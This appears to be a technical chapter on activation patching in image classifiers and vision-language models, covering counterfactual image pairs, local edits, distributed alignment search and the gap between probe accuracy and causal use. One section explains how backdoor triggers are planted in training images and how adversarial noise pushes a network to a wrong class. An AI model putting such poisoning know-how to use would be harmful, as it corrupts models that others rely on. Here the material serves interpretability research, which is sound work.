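Researchers can avoid a shift caused by noise by using a counterfactual pair of two intact images. The second image serves the same purpose as the swapped word in a language experiment. As with swapped words, patching finds only sites that respond to the difference between the two inputs.

The two images in a good pair differ in only one property, because a patch carries over every difference at the site, including accidental ones. Both images resemble the training data. The change between them has a known effect on the output, since a restoration score divides by the difference between the two runs' outputs.

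These requirements can conflict. Editing out a zebra's stripes changes a single property, but the network has probably never seen a zebra without stripes. Using a horse instead is more realistic, but horses also differ from zebras in their ears, mane and build.

### Three partners for one zebra

A photograph of a zebra on grass can be paired with three others: the same grass with no animal, a horse on the same grass, and the same zebra on a street. Researchers can use the first pair to study how the classifier detects the zebra, the second to study how it distinguishes a zebra from a horse, and the third to study what the surroundings contribute.

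Suppose the zebra logit is simply the sum of what three sites add to it. One site adds 2 for a four-legged animal, another adds 3 for stripes, and the last adds 0.5 for grass, because zebras in the training photographs often stood on it. The original photograph then scores 5.5. Patching each site from the original into its partner gives these restoration scores:

| Partner image | Zebra logit of partner | Gap to original | Animal site | Stripe site | Grass site |
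|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grass | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Horse on grass | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0 | **1.0** | 0 |
| Zebra on a street | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | **1.0** |

A researcher who used only the horse pair would wrongly conclude that the animal site plays no part in recognising zebras, because the site plays the same part for horses. The street pair gives the grass site a perfect score, although that site contributes less than a tenth of the logit. Researchers should therefore report the gap along with the score.

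The scores depend on the choice of output too. If the animal site also adds 2 to the horse logit, measuring the zebra logit minus the horse logit cancels the animal site's effect in the first pair as well, and the stripe site's score rises from 0.6 to 1.0. Real networks are more complicated because their sites interact.

### Pairing existing photographs

The simplest method is to find two suitable photographs. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) did this with three collections whose labels already describe each picture in parts. In one, each photograph has a subject, a verb and an object, so "puppy, lying, grass" can be paired with "goat, lying, grass". The other two supplied objects in different states and faces with different expressions. They call these semantic image pairs, and the whole method NOTICE.

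Both photographs are real, so neither contains editing artefacts, but only their labels match. The grass may be a lawn in one picture and a hillside in the other, and the goat may differ in size or position. Golovanevsky and colleagues accept this variation because earlier work found that vision transformers recognise objects against many backgrounds. That finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because a network can give the right answer on any background and still have activations that depend on the background, and patching copies those activations.

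Differences in object position are a further problem for image classifiers. NOTICE patches text tokens in two vision-language models, BLIP and LLaVA, so the puppy's position in the photograph matters little. In a classifier, copying one image token from the puppy photograph could put part of the puppy into an empty corner of the goat photograph. Loosely matched photographs are safer for patching the CLS token, because it has no location in the picture.

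The choice of pair clearly affected the results. When Golovanevsky and colleagues patched MLPs in BLIP, semantic pairs gave large effects in the middle layers, but with Gaussian noise only the last layer stood out. They also made pairs with an image generator, for example by moving a man from sand to a chair, and these gave nearly the same pattern as the paired photographs. They consider semantic pairs more reliable, partly because the middle layers also stood out when they swapped words and in earlier studies of language models. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show which method is more accurate, because nobody knows which layers should stand out in BLIP.

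### Painting an object out

Editing one photograph keeps the camera angle, the lighting and most of the background the same in both images. To produce the empty-grass picture, a researcher outlines the zebra with a segmentation program, deletes it and uses an inpainting program to fill the hole with plausible grass. However, a network could respond to the zebra's shadow if it remains, or to the new grass if it is smoother than the old.

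The background can also lead a model to name an object that has been removed. To exclude such cases, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, removed objects from photographs of everyday scenes and kept a pair only if the model named the object in the original but not in the edited version. Applying this test to three models reduced 6,403 annotated objects to 2,248. They then used 50 of the images for patching, copying the output of one attention head at a time from the run on the original image into the run on the inpainted one.

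This filter ensures that removing the object changes the answer. It also excludes pictures in which the model missed the object or the background was enough to produce the name, so the results don't cover them. For example, the filter would drop a pair if the classifier still answered "zebra" for an empty savannah, although that pair would be good evidence about context. Other researchers use inpainted pairs to extract circuits for single classes, and the same caution applies to their results.

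### Repainting one part of a picture

In *V-SEAM* (2025), Wang, Hu and Jiang replace an object, an attribute or a relation instead of only removing something. They object that both retrieved photographs and fully redrawn ones can change the background or even the main object. Their own procedure works as follows:

1. Start with a yes-or-no question about a photograph, such as "Is the chair made of wood?"
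2. Have a language model change one part of the question, here "wood" to "metal", using ten handwritten examples as a guide.
3. Find the relevant region of the photograph and outline it with a segmentation program.
4. Have an image editor redraw only that region to match the new question.
5. Inspect the result, and keep it only if the model under study answers correctly for the original and wrongly for the edit.

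The inspection removed about 10% of the edits, either because they had failed or because something outside the region had changed. To check how much the remaining edits changed the whole image, Wang and colleagues passed each original and its edited version through CLIP's image encoder and computed the cosine similarity of the two outputs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

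| Change to the picture | Questions about colour | Questions about indoor objects | Questions about actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local edit | **0.92** | **0.90** | **0.85** |
| Lightest Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Masking | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Redrawing the whole picture | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Local edits preserved far more of the image than full redrawing did, which is a good reason to prefer them. But light noise, which changes no meaningful property, scored nearly as high, and an unedited photograph would score a perfect 1. A single similarity score for the whole image therefore can't show whether an edit changed the right thing or where any unwanted change occurred.

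A more direct check is to compare the pixels outside the edited region. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for 60 image pairs. Each pair comes with one question, such as "Can I swim here now?", whose answer is safe for one image and unsafe for the other. A mask marks the region that was supposed to change. Only 14 of the 60 pairs were identical outside the mask.

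Two annotators independently reviewed every example, and both had to agree that the images and the question were harmless on their own and that the combinations had the intended labels. But people judging what a picture means may not notice a slightly bluer sky. The count also doesn't measure how serious the leakage was, since a faint difference in a few pixels is enough to put a pair among the 46. Many image generators compress and rebuild the entire picture, which changes pixels everywhere. Pasting the original pixels back outside the mask would prevent this but might leave a visible seam.

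Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues patched the image tokens that overlap the mask in three vision-language models. Patching in early layers of the language model shifted the verdict but generally recovered less than the full gap. Leaked differences outside the mask could explain some of the shortfall. The image encoder could also contribute, because its attention heads spread information about the edited region to other tokens before the language model receives any of them. This spreading happens even in pairs with no differences outside the mask, so comparing the 14 clean pairs with the other 46 would help separate the two explanations.

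These pairs also show why researchers have to check the change in output separately for each model. Two of the models correctly distinguished 25 of the 60 pairs, and the third distinguished only 15. For the rest, the annotators' labels changed but the model's output didn't change as intended, so there was no suitable difference in output for patching to restore.

### Attributes that change together

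Even a perfectly confined edit can alter more than one property. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier trained to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond hair correlates with being female and wearing heavy makeup. An editing method that moves a picture straight across the classifier's boundary between "blond" and "not blond" can therefore also change the person's apparent gender. A researcher who patches between the original and edited pictures might then find where the model represents gender and mistake it for where the model represents hair colour.

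Other methods follow the classifier's gradients, which indicate how each small change to the picture would affect the output. Bender and colleagues warn that this often produces adversarial noise instead of a meaningful change, so the label flips but the hair stays blond.

Their alternative is to move the picture along one learned direction at a time and let an image generator render the result. Applied to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, this method revealed that the classifier relied on railway tracks. The direction's automatic name was "tracks", but the edited pictures showed that it stood more specifically for a central view down a receding track. The zebra on a street is meant to detect this kind of dependence. The finding also weakens the case for ignoring background differences between paired photographs.

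Moving the zebra from a savannah to a street also changes several attributes at once. It replaces grass with tarmac, but it probably also changes the light, adds straight edges and introduces cars. A site located with this pair might respond to any of these, so "context" describes its role only broadly. Testing several streets would help rule out effects peculiar to one, and testing a zebra on sand would show whether removing the grass is enough to produce the effect.

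### Mirror images

A flip pair needs no image generator. For questions about left and right, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* mirrored the photograph and swapped the correct answer. Mirroring keeps everything in the scene, including colours and textures, and adds no inpainting artefacts. The study kept only pairs for which the model answered correctly on both images.

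Mirroring, however, moves the whole scene, even when the question concerns only one or two objects. It makes any writing unreadable, and each image token now represents what was on the opposite side. Patching all the image tokens together still makes sense, but patching a single one swaps unrelated pieces of the picture. For an ordinary classifier, a flip pair is little use for testing "zebra", because a mirrored zebra is still a zebra. It could serve as a control, since a site that strongly affects the zebra logit when patched between the two mirror images is responding to something other than the animal's identity.

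The same study also used drawings of coloured shapes, in which a program can change the shape or its position and leave everything else the same. In a task where the model had to say where an object was, the researchers patched the text tokens in every layer, so that the text tokens and image tokens carried information about different pictures. The answer always followed the image tokens with drawings, but it followed the text tokens in 89.9% of cases with mirrored photographs.

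The researchers suggest that cluttered photographs may require the model to find the object first. But the pairs are also built differently, since the drawings move a single shape and the photographs reverse an entire scene. This difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because answers to questions about how two objects relate followed the text tokens with both kinds of pair (98.0% for drawings and 91.4% for photographs).

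### Triggers and adversarial noise

In some pairs, the two images show the same subject but produce very different outputs. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and relabels them as a class the attacker chooses. The trained network then works normally on images without the trigger but predicts that class when the trigger appears. The same photograph with and without the trigger makes an unusually clean pair, because a researcher who knows the trigger knows exactly what changed.

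Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, used such pairs to study 33 backdoored networks in which the trigger worked on 97.7% of images on average. They didn't patch one image's activations into another. Instead they averaged the difference between the triggered and clean activations over many pairs:

direction at a layer = average of (activations with trigger − activations without it).

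Adding this direction to all the tokens of clean images at one chosen layer produced the attacker's class 93.7% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the CLS token alone.

Which layers worked depended on the trigger. For a fixed pattern, such as a small square, adding the direction to all tokens worked from the earliest layers. That result is less informative than it seems, because adding the average difference so early comes close to pasting the trigger into the picture. Triggers that vary from image to image, such as a subtle warping, were harder to reproduce in early layers. The CLS token generally had little influence at first, then gained it within two or three layers. Karayalçin and colleagues found that the position of those layers varied between attacks.

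If a backdoored classifier calls a zebra a horse whenever there is a yellow square in the corner, patching can trace how the square causes the error, but it won't find what normally separates zebras from horses. Printing the word "horse" across the zebra can mislead models such as CLIP, which respond to writing, but it has the same limitation because it tests the influence of a written word. The letters also cover part of the animal.

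Adversarial noise consists of pixel changes too small for a person to notice, computed to push the network towards a chosen wrong class. In a student project, *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu added such noise to 256 photographs and tested them on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network. In one case, GoogLeNet classified a sombrero as a "magnetic compass" with 100% confidence. They then restored one filter at a time to its activation on the clean image and computed a restoration score from logit differences.

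For each image, one filter typically stood out, scoring about 0.2 above the average filter. But across the 256 images, there were 184 different top filters. Rathi and Yu found 54 when they varied only the target class, and 87 when they varied only the photograph. The top filter therefore depended on both the photograph and the attack's target class.

Of the 256 top filters, 254 were in layer 32 or later. Rathi and Yu infer that the network processes clean and adversarial images alike at first and differently only later. Alternatively, adversarial differences may already be present early on but spread over many filters, so that restoring any single one has little effect. Restoring whole early layers would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, an adversarial pair for the zebra would show how the noise leads to the "horse" output, a process that may have little to do with stripes.

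### Two videos with one label

Most of the pairs so far rely on a change in the model's answer. In *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, Chereddy (2026) studied a pair in which the answer stays the same. One ten-second video shows a bowling strike and the other shows the ball rolling into the gutter. A 12-layer video transformer trained to name human actions correctly labels both "bowling", with logits of 17.0 and 16.5. The model has no class for success or failure, and a restoration score would have to divide by the small gap of 0.5 between the logits.

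Chereddy therefore measured the effect inside the network. The reference is D, the difference between the strike and gutter activations at layer 11, the last layer. After patching one component from the strike run into the gutter run, the activations at layer 11 change by some amount P. The recovery is

recovery = (length of P / length of D) × 100%,

with a minus sign if P points away from D. Patching a single attention block in layers 4 to 10 gave 38% to 54%, and patching a single MLP gave 42% to 60%. The MLP scored higher in every layer from 4 to 9, but attention scored higher in layer 10. Chereddy concludes that attention gathers evidence about the outcome and MLPs assemble it into a concept. In an earlier write-up, Chereddy had reported more than 100% for any single MLP from layer 4 onwards, so the figures changed a good deal between versions.

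The formula is a problem for this interpretation, because it compares lengths and uses direction only for the sign. Suppose that D is (10, 0) and a patch moves the activations by (1, 5). The length of P is √26, or about 5.1, so the formula gives 51%. But the patch has covered only a tenth of the distance in the direction of the strike, and most of its movement is sideways. Measuring only the part of P that lies along D would give 10%:

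directed recovery = (P · D) / (D · D).

Activations with hundreds of dimensions or more have a lot of room to move sideways, so the published percentages may overstate how much of the strike signal each component restores.

Whether D represents success and failure is also uncertain. The two videos are separate recordings, which can differ in many details besides the pins. Chereddy trained a linear probe to tell them apart, and it reached 100% accuracy from the first layer, which Chereddy attributes to superficial differences. The length of the difference then grew from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 at the end, and Chereddy takes this late growth as a sign of a more abstract signal. But each layer adds to the residual stream, so the difference between any two videos might grow like this. Chereddy acknowledges that background textures could be responsible.

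Two different strikes would make a useful control. If their activations diverge as much as those of a strike and a gutter ball, the growing difference has nothing to do with the outcome. The zebra on a street needs the same kind of control because its label also stays the same. A second photograph of a zebra on grass would show how much the activations vary when the context doesn't change.

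## What has patching found when objects are placed exactly on image patches?

Two photographs of zebras differ in many small ways, so some researchers generate their images with a program instead. If the program aligns each object with the patch grid, they know in advance which image tokens represent it, just as they know which tokens spell a name in a text prompt. On a blank background, removing an object changes only the pixels in those patches. If the runs with and without the object later differ at another token, attention must have carried the difference there.

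Because the model takes no text prompt, researchers set its task by fine-tuning. They take a pretrained vision transformer, replace its long list of classes with a short one, such as "same" and "different", and train it further on the drawings. The network then performs that one task on every image. Any other task requires another round of training, which produces a different network.

### Comparing two objects

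In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) used such drawings to study how vision transformers judge whether two objects match. They combined 16 shapes with 16 colours to make 256 objects. Each object fits inside a single large image patch or a block of four smaller ones. Its position within that space and its pixel values vary slightly, so the network can't succeed by comparing single pixels.

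They fine-tuned each network on one of two tasks. In the discrimination task, the image contains two objects, and the right answer is "same" only if they match in both shape and colour. The relational match-to-sample task uses two pairs of objects and asks whether the pairs have the same relation:

answer = "same" if (object 1 matches object 2) = (object 3 matches object 4).

The correct answer for two red stars and two blue crosses is "same", because both pairs match. The answer is also "same" when neither pair matches. The network therefore has to compute whether each pair matches and then compare the two results.

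Most of the analysis concerns the image encoder of CLIP, which has 12 layers, numbered from 0 to 11. After fine-tuning on 6,400 images, its accuracy on new images was 99.3% in the discrimination task and 98.3% in the matching task. A network of the same design without pretraining reached 80.5% in discrimination and 50.1% in matching, where it did no better than guessing.

Lepori and colleagues first examined the attention heads. In the early layers, the tokens of an object attended mostly to each other, with a peak at layer 3. Attention to the other object in the pair peaked at layer 6 in the discrimination task and layer 5 in the matching task. In the matching task, attention between the two pairs came next. This order suggests that the network builds a description of each object and then compares the descriptions. Attention only shows where information could have moved, so they used patching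 to find out what the tokens contain.

### Swapping only an object's colour

Copying a whole token from one image to another would transfer shape, colour and everything else together. To transfer colour alone, Lepori and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which swaps only part of a vector and uses training to determine which part. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

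Geiger and colleagues explain the idea with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1. It has two hidden values:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1. Suppose a researcher runs it with p = 0 and q = 1, and wants to change p to 1 by patching from a run where both are 1. The first run has hidden values (−0.34, 0.94) and the second has (0.60, 1.28). Copying h₁ from the second run into the first gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. The output should now be "true", but it stays "false" because each hidden value depends on both p and q.

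Rotating the hidden values by 20 degrees undoes the mixing and gives back (p, q). The researcher can then copy the first coordinate, rotate back and get (0.60, 1.28), which produces "true". In a large network nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. For colour, Lepori and colleagues searched for it like this:

1. Take an image whose two objects differ only in colour, such as an orange cross and a brown cross. The network answers "different".
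2. Take a source image that contains a brown object and whose correct answer is also "different".
3. At one layer, save the tokens of the orange cross and of the brown source object, and multiply both by a rotation matrix.
4. Replace some of the rotated coordinates of the orange cross with those of the source object, rotate back, and let the network finish its computation.
5. Adjust the rotation and the choice of coordinates by gradient descent until the answer becomes "same". The network's own weights stay fixed.
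6. Test the finished swap on new images.

They also trained the swap to turn "same" into "different", and repeated the search for shape and for each layer. The design rules out some easy ways to turn "different" into "same". Copying the source image's answer wouldn't work, since that answer is also "different". The swap also has to leave the shape intact, or the two crosses would no longer match.

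In the early layers, the search found separate subspaces (the sets of directions that a swap replaces) for shape and colour, so Lepori and colleagues could change one property of an object without disturbing the other. From layer 5 onwards, swaps on the object's tokens did no better than chance. The tokens may still contain the colour at that point, but the network has probably begun comparing the objects, so changing the colour comes too late.

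Chance is 50% here, so a score near 50% is weak evidence of anything. A swap that merely damages a token could score 50% by turning "same" into "different" every time but never the reverse. In the matching task, scores stayed near 50% in deeper layers. Lepori and colleagues point out that a swap could reach this level there by transferring the final answer instead of a colour or shape.

They also inserted vectors for invented colours and shapes into both objects to see whether the network could compare things it had never encountered. This worked best when the invented vector was the sum of two real ones, and somewhat less well when it was an average. Vectors sampled from the range of real values had limited success, and completely random vectors didn't work at all. So the network's ability to compare objects extends beyond a memorised list of 256, though only to some kinds of vector.

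### Can a trained swap create the effect it finds?

A search that adjusts a swap until the output changes might succeed by a route that the network never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) make this objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* One of their examples is a network that simply copies its input x to its output:

hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

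Without patching, the output depends only on h₃, because h₁ has no effect on it and h₂, which would affect it, is always 0. Suppose a run with x = 1, which has hidden values (1, 0, 1), is patched from a run with x = 5 along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁, and the patch adds half of this difference to h₁ and half to h₂. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the x = 5 run, even though the patch did not change h₃.

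In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" and criticise the test for it. Under this test, a swap is an illusion if most of its effect disappears after removing the part of the direction that has no effect downstream. In the copying network, even h₃ fails this test. Patching h₃ gives the right output of 5, but after the removal the output is only 1.8. Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak, because some of the swaps produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time.

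The reply shows that the test can reject a correct explanation, but not that the diagonal patch is a good account of how the copying network works. The two sides are closer on where to look than their titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues themselves present a successful use of distributed alignment search, and they argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem than the inside of an MLP.

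For this reason, Lepori and colleagues made their swaps in the residual stream. As a control, they repeated the swaps with the wrong object from the source image, which did no better than chance. This rules out swaps that flip the answer whatever they insert. A swap could still work by feeding a colour signal the network doesn't use into a direction that affects its output, because the right source object would supply that signal too.

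The task makes such a shortcut harder, however. A fixed push towards "same" isn't enough, because the answer depends on whether the inserted colour matches that of another object in the image. With 16 colours, the swap would have to insert something that the network can compare like a real colour, so the simplest version of the objection seems unlikely to explain these results.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) made the general worry more serious by proving that, under fairly weak assumptions, a search that can use any reversible transformation, not just rotations, can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, swaps of this kind worked 100% of the time in language models with random weights. Lepori and colleagues used rotations, which are far more restricted.

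Rotations can produce false features too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Parasite Features*, though under stricter conditions than for transformations that are only slightly more flexible. Using the more flexible kind on language models, they found a swap that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, which isn't a rule of English. They also found an apparent "carry the one" signal in a model that adds two-digit numbers, but deleting it only lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. A similar test for the drawings would be to delete the colour subspace from CLIP and check whether it can still compare colours.

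### Flipping a judgment about one pair

In the matching task, the network needs an intermediate result for each pair before it can answer. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to predict from a pair's tokens whether its objects matched. The probes were nearly perfect from about layer 5 onward.

The probe's weights also give one direction for "same" and one for "different". The researchers added the "different" direction to the tokens of a matching pair and checked whether the model's final answer changed to "different". This worked reliably at layer 5 but mostly failed in deeper layers, although the probe could still decode the judgment there.

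As a control, they added the direction that agreed with the pair's actual relation, such as "same" for a matching pair. This had little effect at any layer, so adding such a vector doesn't generally disrupt the network. The matching task provides another check. If both pairs match, changing one judgment should turn the final answer from "same" to "different". If only one pair matches, changing that pair's judgment should turn the final answer from "different" to "same". A direction that only pushed the output towards "different" would get the second case wrong.

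The result held for CLIP and DINOv2, which were both pretrained on more than 100 million images. It was much weaker in three networks with less pretraining, though these were still correct on 88% to 93% of new images. A vision transformer can evidently do well at the matching task without this mechanism.

### Counting squares and rectangles

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang copied whole tokens, so their patching needed no training. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32, a 12-layer vision transformer with 32-pixel image patches, to count from 1 to 10 objects in drawings. The objects are black squares that fill one image patch and black rectangles that fill three in a row, so counting the black image patches doesn't give the number of objects. They used 1,000 drawings, 100 for each count, and the network reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test images.

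In the main example, the network counts 2 objects in a clean image with a square and a rectangle, and 1 in a corrupted image without the rectangle. Huang and Chang patched one layer at a time and measured the logit difference between "2" and "1".

| Tokens patched | From | Into | Change in the predicted count | Layers where this works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Clean run | Corrupted run | 1 to 2 | Early |
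| Empty space where the rectangle was | Corrupted run | Clean run | 2 to 1 | Early |
| Square | Clean run | Corrupted run | 1 to 2 | **Middle** |
| Square | Corrupted run | Clean run | 2 to 1 | **Middle** |
| CLS token | Clean run | Corrupted run | 1 to 2 | Final |
| CLS token | Corrupted run | Clean run | 2 to 1 | Final |

The early-layer results for the rectangle are unsurprising, because replacing its tokens before the first attention layer is the same as drawing the rectangle into the picture or erasing it.

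The square is more informative because it appears in both images and looks identical in each. Its token can differ between the two runs only through what it has picked up from other tokens. When copying this token changes the count, the token must therefore contain some information about the rest of the image. This inference depends on the drawings being aligned exactly with the patches, and it is much clearer than what can usually be inferred from photographs.

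Huang and Chang patched 20 pairs of images with various counts and report that the pattern is general, but they give no success rate. All the pairs went through the same trained network. Their examples with three and four objects, in which they again number the layers from 0, show that the transfer is incomplete:

| Clean image | Corrupted image | Objects patched from the clean run | Highest count reached | Layers |
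|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle and 2 squares (3) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle | 2 | 7–8 |
| Rectangle and 2 squares (3) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle and 1 square | 2 | Not given |
| Rectangle and 2 squares (3) | 2 squares (2) | Both squares | **3** | 6–9 |
| Rectangle and 3 squares (4) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle | 2 | 6–8 |
| Rectangle and 3 squares (4) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle and 1 square | 3 | 6–7 |
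| Rectangle and 3 squares (4) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle and 2 squares | Less than 4 | None restored 4 |

Only one of these patches restored the full count, and in that case just one object was missing. When the patched objects were already in the corrupted image, the count rose by exactly one, whether one, two or three objects were missing. The rectangle's token behaves more like a signal that there is something else in the picture than like a total. If it contained the total, copying it from a picture with four objects should have produced a 4.

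Huang and Chang conclude that, in the middle layers, object tokens contain inaccurate information about the count. Another possibility is that these tokens contain the total, but the unpatched background tokens still contain the lower count and reduce the prediction.

Work on vision-language models shows that information about objects spreads into the background. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) drew three coloured squares in a row or column and trained linear probes to read each square's position from its image tokens in the image encoder's output. The probes also worked on the empty background, where they picked out strips in line with each square.

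Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread when they patched image encoders in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*. They swapped the image tokens covering the data points between two scatter plots. In the earliest layer, this always changed the answer as intended. It generally became less effective in later layers, and swapping all the tokens worked better than swapping only the data-point tokens or only the rest. Patching the background tokens along with the objects, one region at a time, would show whether this spread also limits the counting results.

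### Readable but unused, used but hardly readable

Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the count from single tokens. The probes and the patches disagree in most of the network:

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a probe read the count from an object's token? | Hardly | Partly | **Yes, over 90%** |
| Does patching an object that is in both images change the count? | No | **Yes** | No |
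| Can a probe read the count from the CLS token? | Hardly | **Yes, over 90%** | Yes |
| Does patching the CLS token change the count? | No | No | **Yes** |

A probe can succeed where a patch fails because a probe tests whether a token contains information, while a patch tests whether the rest of the network uses it. Suppose a token contains two numbers, a and b, which both encode the count, and the rest of the network computes 3a + 0b. A probe that reads b is perfectly accurate, but changing b has no effect on the output. An object's token in the final layer is an extreme case, because by then the CLS token no longer takes information from it.

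The CLS token in the middle layers needs a different explanation, since the network eventually reads its prediction from this token. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information to it. For example, patching a middle layer might add 1 to the logit difference in favour of "2". If the later layers then add 4 in favour of "1", because all the other tokens still come from the picture with one object, the prediction remains "1" even though the patched information was relevant.

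It's harder to explain how a token can change the prediction when a probe can barely read the count from it. One possible reason is that the probe's task is harder. The probe presumably has to choose among all ten counts, so it scores badly if it confuses 7 with 8. The patch in the main example only has to move the prediction between 1 and 2.

A linear probe can also miss information that the network can use. For example, a token on the left side of the picture might have the value +1 for one object and −1 for two, while a token on the right side has the opposite code. Huang and Chang's probes use the same weights for tokens everywhere in the picture, so they would do no better than chance at distinguishing the two counts. The network could still use the code, because it also has information about each token's position. Nobody has shown that the counting network does this, but a low probe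 score doesn't rule it out.

The same mismatch appears outside vision. In the language model that *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines, a probe could best read the conversation partner's level of expertise at layer 8, but changing the information there did nothing. Changes began to affect the output only near layer 36. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tested tiny models that process nested brackets. A probe could read the nesting depth, but removing this information had almost no effect, while blocking attention to the most recent unclosed bracket made the models fail.

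Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ranked the features of a language model by how much a truth probe relied on them and by how much they influenced the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, compared with 1% for random features. A probe is therefore a reasonable way to find candidates for patching, but its accuracy is weak evidence of which candidates the network uses.

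*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used probes to show that an image encoder contains the number of black stones in a picture. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers blocked attention to the tokens of up to five stones and checked whether the answer fell by the number of stones blocked. They interpret the outcome as evidence that the features found by the probe drive the counting. But blocking a stone's token removes everything about the stone, not just the features the probe reads, so the answer should fall even if the model counts without using those features.

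### Did fine-tuning create the mechanism?

An ordinary image classifier doesn't have to count rectangles or compare crosses, so fine-tuning may have created the mechanisms that patching found. If so, those mechanisms reveal little about how the network recognised zebras before fine-tuning.

Lepori and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning to networks with different pretraining. The separate subspaces for shape and colour were clearer in CLIP and DINOv2 than in the others, so fine-tuning alone can't account for how clear they are. But the researchers also showed that training can install a mechanism of this kind. When they rewarded a network without pretraining for keeping shape and colour apart and for attending first within objects, then within pairs, then between pairs, its accuracy in the matching task rose from 50.1% to 94.1%.

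They also tested the fine-tuned networks on computer-generated scenes of realistic objects on a table, with shadows, varied backgrounds and objects that partly hide each other. CLIP judged 93.9% of these correctly without further training, so what it learned from the drawings wasn't limited to flat shapes on white. DINOv2 scored 48.0%, which is chance level, although its attention showed a similar shift from within objects to between them, so this pattern evidently doesn't guarantee that the comparison works. The evidence that CLIP uses the same mechanism in the realistic scenes also comes from attention patterns, not from swapping colours or shapes.

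*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) used photographs instead of drawings, and a vision transformer trained only to classify images, with no fine-tuning. The photographs showed rooms, with a known distance for each image patch. Sanghavi trained a linear probe to estimate each patch's distance from its token's activations, and the probe worked best around layer 8. In 20 pairs of photographs with very different depths, Sanghavi swapped only the component of the tokens along the probe's direction and measured how much the estimates of probes in later layers shifted. A swap in the middle layers kept 76% of its effect one layer later, whereas a swap in the early layers lost more than 95% within two layers.

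Sanghavi also removed the direction altogether, which increased the probe's error by 49% to 165%, compared with less than 1% for most random directions. This contrast follows largely from the algebra. A linear probe estimates the distance as

w · h + b,

where h is the token, w is the probe's direction and b is a constant. Once the part of h along w is gone, w · h is zero, and the probe gives the same estimate b for every image patch. Its error has to rise whether or not the network ever uses depth.

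The swaps avoid this problem because separate probes in later layers measure the result. They show that some of the depth signal persists through the network, but not that it affects the classification. To test that, a researcher would have to decide which class depth should affect, then swap the same direction and read the class scores.

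## How can an intervention be aimed at one class?

A researcher can query an image classifier only by picking one of its classes and tracking that class's score. The researcher can also patch with images of that class only, or change activations along a direction computed from those images. An intervention is class-conditional if one output class determines its data, its direction or the score used to measure its effect.

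### One patch and six scores

Suppose a classifier has only four classes. In the clean run it receives a photograph of a zebra, and in the corrupted run the same photograph with the animal painted out. Patching one site, which responds to horse-like bodies, produces these logits:

| Run | Zebra | Horse | Tiger | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12 | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Corrupted | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
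| Patched | 7 | 7 | 3 | −1 |

The restoration score depends on which measurement the researcher takes from these numbers:

| Measurement | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Restoration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra logit | 12 | 2 | 7 | 0.50 |
| Zebra minus horse | 5 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Zebra minus tiger | 6 | 0 | 4 | **0.67** |
| Zebra minus the average of all four | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Probability of zebra | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
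| Divergence from the clean run | 0 | 1.33 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The site appears useless when horse is the rival class and important when tiger is. Both results are correct, because the site helps to tell zebras from tigers but not from horses. A score based on a logit difference is therefore hard to interpret unless the rival class is named.

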